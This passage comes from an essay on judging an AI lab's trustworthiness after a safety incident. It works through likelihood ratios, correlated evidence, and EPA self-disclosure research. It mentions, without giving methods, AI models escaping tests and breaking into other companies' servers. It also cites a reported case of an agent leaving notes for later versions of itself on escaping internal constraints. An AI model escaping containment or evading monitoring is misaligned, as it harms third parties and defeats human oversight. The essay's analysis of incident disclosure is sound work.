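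**At one year**, most people will probably have stopped paying attention, and the most useful evidence is what the lab does when few are watching. Has it disclosed any harmless incidents that nobody else had noticed? Can its assessors point to an occasion when the 30-minute rule stopped something valuable? Do the people who run safety have as many staff and as much authority as they did the previous August? A year without a known incident is mildly good news, but Polidoro expects managers to relax under those conditions.

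BP would have passed many checks of this kind in 2006 and 2007, but regulators proposed their record fine more than four years after Texas City. The one-year check is therefore worth repeating every year and extending to parts of the lab that the original incident didn't touch.

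## Putting the evidence together

By this stage an outsider has a starting estimate of the lab's trustworthiness and separate judgements of its promises, the incident, the lab's account, the outside inquiry and the months that followed. The odds rule combines these by multiplication. The example below uses an imaginary lab and illustrative ratios to show how this works and where it can go wrong.

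The claim being tested is that the lab is committed to safety, so prompt disclosure counts for less than it would if the claim were that the lab is candid.

### One lab from start to finish

The outsider starts by thinking that one frontier lab in three is committed, which is odds of 1 to 2. This lab published a safety framework before any law required one. Later, one of its models escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, and that company noticed before the lab did. The lab identified itself within days. It let two outside researchers spend a week investigating questions the lab had chosen, and it promised five fixes. Six months later, it hasn't reported on any of them.

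For each item, the outsider guesses what share of committed labs and of other labs would have produced the same evidence.

| Evidence | Committed labs | Other labs | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 0.50 | 33% |
| Published a framework | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Had an incident that the victim found | 14% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Disclosed it promptly | 78% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.50 | 33% |
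| Allowed a limited outside inquiry | 48% | 40% | 1.2 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Never reported on the promised fixes | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 23% |

The estimate ends about ten points below where it started. After the inquiry, though, it stood at 38%, higher than before the lab's model broke into servers. Such a rise can be reasonable, because an incident tests a lab in ways that quiet months don't. It can also mean that the outsider has counted the same evidence in the lab's favor twice.

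### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each item adds something to the items before it. Suppose the lab's leaders met on the day they learned of the break-in and decided to be open about it. The prompt disclosure and the invitation to the researchers both followed from that decision. The outsider should then ask how many labs of each kind would invite researchers, counting only labs that had already disclosed:

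**joint ratio = ratio for disclosing × ratio for inviting, among labs that disclosed**

If committed and uncommitted labs that disclose are equally likely to send the invitation, the second ratio is 1. The combined ratio for the two items is then 1.3, instead of the table's 1.3 × 1.2, or 1.56. The final odds fall to 0.25, a probability of 20%.

The two reports on the Hugging Face break-in overlap in this way, because OpenAI's August report drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues. Where the reports agree about the agents' motives, an outsider should count that agreement as roughly one piece of evidence. The June alert appears only in OpenAI's report, so it counts as separate evidence.

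People find this correction hard even when they know about the overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) paid participants to estimate an unknown number using four independent computer estimates, in one round 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly, but a go-between averaged each of the other estimates with the 12 before passing it on, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the go-betweens worked and could have recovered the original numbers, whose average is 7.75. Averaging the figures they saw gives about 9.9, because the 12 is included in all four.

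Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap between sources) to 1 (ignored it). The median score was 0.68, or 0.65 when accuracy earned higher pay. It fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task. People can evidently correct for overlap when it is easy to see, so it helps to write down where each fact came from before assigning it a likelihood ratio.

### How wide the honest range is

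A fair-minded outsider could defend quite different ratios, so the next table starts from the corrected estimate of 20% and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Harsh | Middle | Generous | Final estimate if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 11% to 33% |
| Framework | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 19% to 21% |
| Incident | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 15% to 24% |
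| Disclosure and inquiry together | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 16% to 26% |
| No report on the fixes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11% to 29% |

With starting odds of 1 to 2, the chance that the lab is committed is 6% using all the harsh ratios and 44% using all the generous ones. If the starting odds vary as well, the range is 3% to 61%. Reporting the 20% estimate without that range would be misleading. The calculation is still useful because it shows that anyone who starts at 1 to 2 ends up below 50%, even with all the generous ratios.

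The starting odds matter most, and more research into this particular lab can't settle them. Among the pieces of evidence, the lab's silence about the fixes matters most, and the lab could end it at any time. On the outsider's figures, 60% of committed labs and 20% of others would have published progress that outsiders could check. Publishing would therefore have had a likelihood ratio of 3 and put the estimate at 60% instead of the current 20%. Different judgments about the framework would change the estimate by about three percentage points.

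### What each kind of evidence is worth

The figures below are rough judgements. A ratio above 1 favours the lab, and each applies to whichever quality the evidence mainly concerns.

| Evidence | Direction | Rough strength | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Slightly favourable | 1.1, or about 1 where the law requires one | Precise limits that have delayed a product |
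| Informal assurance | Barely favourable | 1.0 to 1.05 | The same promise in a contract |
| Disclosure | Favourable, mainly for candour | 1.2 if the victim already knew, 2 if nobody did | Damaging facts that only the lab could have revealed |
| Correction | Favourable for candour, though the original error counts against the lab | Up to 2.5, or about 1 if others were about to expose the error | The lab makes it before investigators arrive |
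| Outside inquiry | Invitation favourable, findings either way | 1.2 to 1.6 for the invitation, 2 for a clean report without hidden redactions | Investigators who choose their own questions |
| Reform | Favourable if kept, unfavourable if dropped | 1.1 after a month, 2 after a year, 0.5 or less if the lab drops it or never reports on it | High cost, and somebody outside who can confirm it |
| Insider testimony | Usually unfavourable | 0.3 for specific criticism, 1.0 to 1.3 for silence | Documents, or witnesses who saw different things |

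Insider testimony needs to be checked for overlap, like other evidence. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Reuters report on the Hugging Face incident in which three people described notes an OpenAI agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Only one of them said that earlier tests had included cases where monitoring was disconnected. Three accounts of the notes are much better evidence than one if each person saw the notes, but if all three had read the same internal summary, their accounts are good evidence that the summary exists and no better than a single account on whether it was right.

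### Common errors

Outsiders can easily make the mistake of punishing a lab for reporting an incident, because they see its report but not what its rivals have kept quiet. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) describes experiments in which some participants allowed fully for information they hadn't been shown, but many formed beliefs as if it didn't exist. Professionals also disagree about how to interpret self-reporting. For *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) spoke to inspectors at the US Environmental Protection Agency about plants that report their own violations. One inspector would be less suspicious of such a plant, while another would be more suspicious, reasoning that a plant that makes one mistake is probably making others.

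The second inspector has a point about competence, but it is a mistake to think less of the reporting lab without also thinking less of its silent rivals. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The few cases with a full public account can't support a ranking of labs.

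Rewarding a well-written report is the opposite mistake. A sign of this mistake is that readers feel reassured but can't name one fact in the report that the lab would rather have kept private. Victims can be persuasive too. Astral Codex Ten notes that Hugging Face benefits when people use AI models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's chief executive shared commentary praising a Chinese model of that kind for defending the company, though the model hadn't done so.

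After an incident, a dozen articles may rest on one company statement, and a reader who counts each article as separate evidence becomes more confident without learning anything new. In another experiment, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave participants two newspaper articles about forecasts of German economic growth. Many participants treated the forecasts as separate even though they were linked. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that beliefs are too sensitive to the "telling and re-telling of stories".

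People who favour a lab explain the same conduct differently depending on which lab did it. An admirer of Anthropic might call its break-ins a contractor's slip but call OpenAI's reckless, while an admirer of OpenAI might dwell on the months Anthropic took to notice its own. Swapping the labs' names in one's own explanation is a quick test for this bias. A lab's good record belongs in the starting odds that it is trustworthy, and using it again to soften every later piece of evidence counts it repeatedly.

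The last error is to judge events without first writing down what one expects. A sign of this error is that every outcome seems to confirm the same opinion. OpenAI gave no date when it promised a technical report, as Fortune (2026) noted in July, but an outsider could have chosen a deadline, such as the end of September, and listed what the report should contain. OpenAI's August report would probably have passed this test. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten set a similar condition for his view of OpenAI's pause in training. He took the pause as evidence against the theory that the incident was marketing, but promised to "eat crow" if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

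An outsider's current estimate should also equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by the chance of each. Before the six-month check, the estimate for the imaginary lab was 33%, after the correction for overlap. The outsider's figures implied a two-thirds chance of silence, which would lower the estimate to 20%, and a one-third chance of a proper report, which would raise it to 60%. The weighted average is again 33%. An outsider who would lower the estimate after silence must therefore be willing to raise it after a proper report.

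### When labs learn what outsiders reward

Labs can read the same evidence as outsiders and work out what earns trust. Suppose 60% of committed labs and 30% of other labs would disclose an incident that nobody else had noticed. Outsiders then start to reward disclosure, and both kinds of lab respond.

| | Committed labs that disclose | Other labs that disclose | Ratio for disclosing | Ratio for hiding an incident that later comes out |
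|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| After the reward | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.33 |

Disclosure becomes weaker evidence in the lab's favour, and concealment becomes stronger evidence against it. An outsider who keeps using the old ratio of 2 will overrate the imitators.

Toffel and Short argue that regulators often destroy a signal by making it easy to send. The EPA advertised one waste-reduction programme as "free, voluntary, flexible", and firms could join by filling in a short online form. Another programme gave its members publicity material regardless of their later results, including draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign.

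Some safety measures are useful even if an uncommitted lab adopts them only to imitate a rival. Disclosures give outsiders facts they can use, and a secure test environment makes it harder for models to escape, while a copied safety framework gives outsiders only a document. Outsiders should therefore give most of their credit to measures that would be useful even from an insincere lab. But such a lab will stop when the credit stops, so outsiders have good reason to check at times it can't predict.

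Labs can also easily imitate more trustworthy ones by disclosing only minor incidents. The violations that American plants reported to the EPA included illegal shipments of hazardous waste, but also missing paperwork and badly labelled materials. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), an earlier draft, mentions research suggesting that firms didn't report significant violations because the EPA's terms were unfavorable. A lab that regularly publishes harmless incidents may be unusually open, or may be trying to build goodwill. Outsiders can't tell which until it has something serious to report.

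### Whether disclosure should earn leniency

Labs that disclose incidents currently have reason to regret it. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that in October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and that it planned to make executives testify. A rival that has found an embarrassing incident of its own can see what happened to the labs that disclosed theirs. A note published by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, calls the result a perverse incentive, in which the companies best able to understand failures are the most reluctant to document them.

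Since 1995, the EPA has reduced or waived penalties under its Audit Policy for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. They must also find and report the violation before a regulator or third party probably would have found it. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

Under similar terms, OpenAI would have received nothing for disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim had found it first. Anthropic would have had a better case for its first three incidents, which it reported within a week of finding them.

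Toffel and Short tested whether plants that used the policy later did better. They matched 688 plants that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and penalties, for a total sample of 19,986 plants. Among plants that had to report toxic releases, accidental releases fell by 20% at the disclosing plants relative to the others. This relative fall was 23% at plants with clean records, but only 7% and not statistically significant at plants with recent violations. Regulators likewise cut inspections by 23% at disclosing plants with clean records, but made no detectable cut at those with recent violations. In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the lighter enforcement seemed warranted.

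This evidence somewhat favors leniency, with some reservations. The plants reported their own release figures, and matching can't rule out that the disclosing plants already had better managers. The gap between plants with clean records and past violators also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the gap suggests that a disclosure from a lab with a bad record should earn less credit than the same disclosure from a lab with a good one.

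The case against leniency is that a lab has less reason to prevent the next incident if it can always confess and receive a light penalty. Victims may also feel that the authorities have let the lab off. Leniency also seems to depend on fear of getting caught. In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short review several studies and find that companies are most likely to confess when they expect to be found out.

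A simple calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a lab faces a $1 million fine for hiding an incident and a 10% chance of being caught. Hiding it costs $100,000 on average, so the lab has a financial reason to confess only if confessing costs less than that. If better inspection raises the chance of discovery to 50%, regulators can charge a lab that confesses a fine of almost $500,000 and still give it a reason to do so. This calculation leaves out reputation and lawsuits, but it suggests that leniency has to be generous mainly where inspection is weak.

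A sensible compromise is to reduce the penalty for labs that disclose an incident promptly and completely, deny that reduction to labs that repeat the failure, and make every lab repair the harm it caused. Regulators would also need heavier penalties for concealing incidents and for failing to look for them, or labs would do better by staying ignorant. Curi reports that a new federal task force announced in October that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. If officials enforce that rule, prompt disclosure will earn a lab little credit with outsiders.

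Outsiders shouldn't be lenient when estimating a lab's trustworthiness, whatever penalty it receives. Wijk and colleagues let their wish to encourage future disclosures influence how they wrote their report. That aim is good, but a gentler report gives every reader a less accurate picture. A reduced fine is a better reward for disclosure because everyone can see it and nobody has to believe anything false.

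### One estimate, three decisions

A regulator, a customer and a job applicant could all accept the estimate of 20% for the imaginary lab and still act differently.

The regulator can't fine the lab based on that number, because a low chance of commitment doesn't prove that the lab broke a rule. But the number is a good reason to inspect this lab before others and to refuse any request for lighter scrutiny. The regulator may also be able to order the lab to report on its five fixes, which would replace the outsider's most influential guess about the evidence with a fact.

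The customer has to compare a benefit with a risk. Suppose a hospital thinks a committed lab has a 1% chance a year of leaking the hospital's data and an uncommitted lab has a 5% chance. If it puts the probability that the lab is committed at 20%, the combined chance of a leak is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%, or 4.2% a year. If a leak of patient records would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $840,000 a year, so the hospital shouldn't connect the records to a service worth $500,000 a year. If a leak of staff rotas would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $42,000 a year, so connecting only the rotas would be worthwhile if the service then saved more than that each year.

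The hospital doesn't need a more precise estimate, because it would have to think the lab at least 63% likely to be committed before connecting patient records, and even the generous ratios give only 44%. It should still look at other suppliers, though switching to one that is also 20% likely to be committed wouldn't help.

The width of the range matters more for the applicant. Suppose she would take the job only if the lab had at least a one-in-three chance of being committed, because an uncommitted lab would ignore her objections. At 20% she should decline, but under the generous ratios she should accept. She also has a hiring manager who wants to persuade her, which the hospital may lack. She can ask what happened to each of the five fixes, and whether she could speak to outside evaluators without permission. Another applicant, offered the authority to stop a training run, might accept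 at 20% because the lab so clearly needs someone to use that authority, but should get it in writing first.
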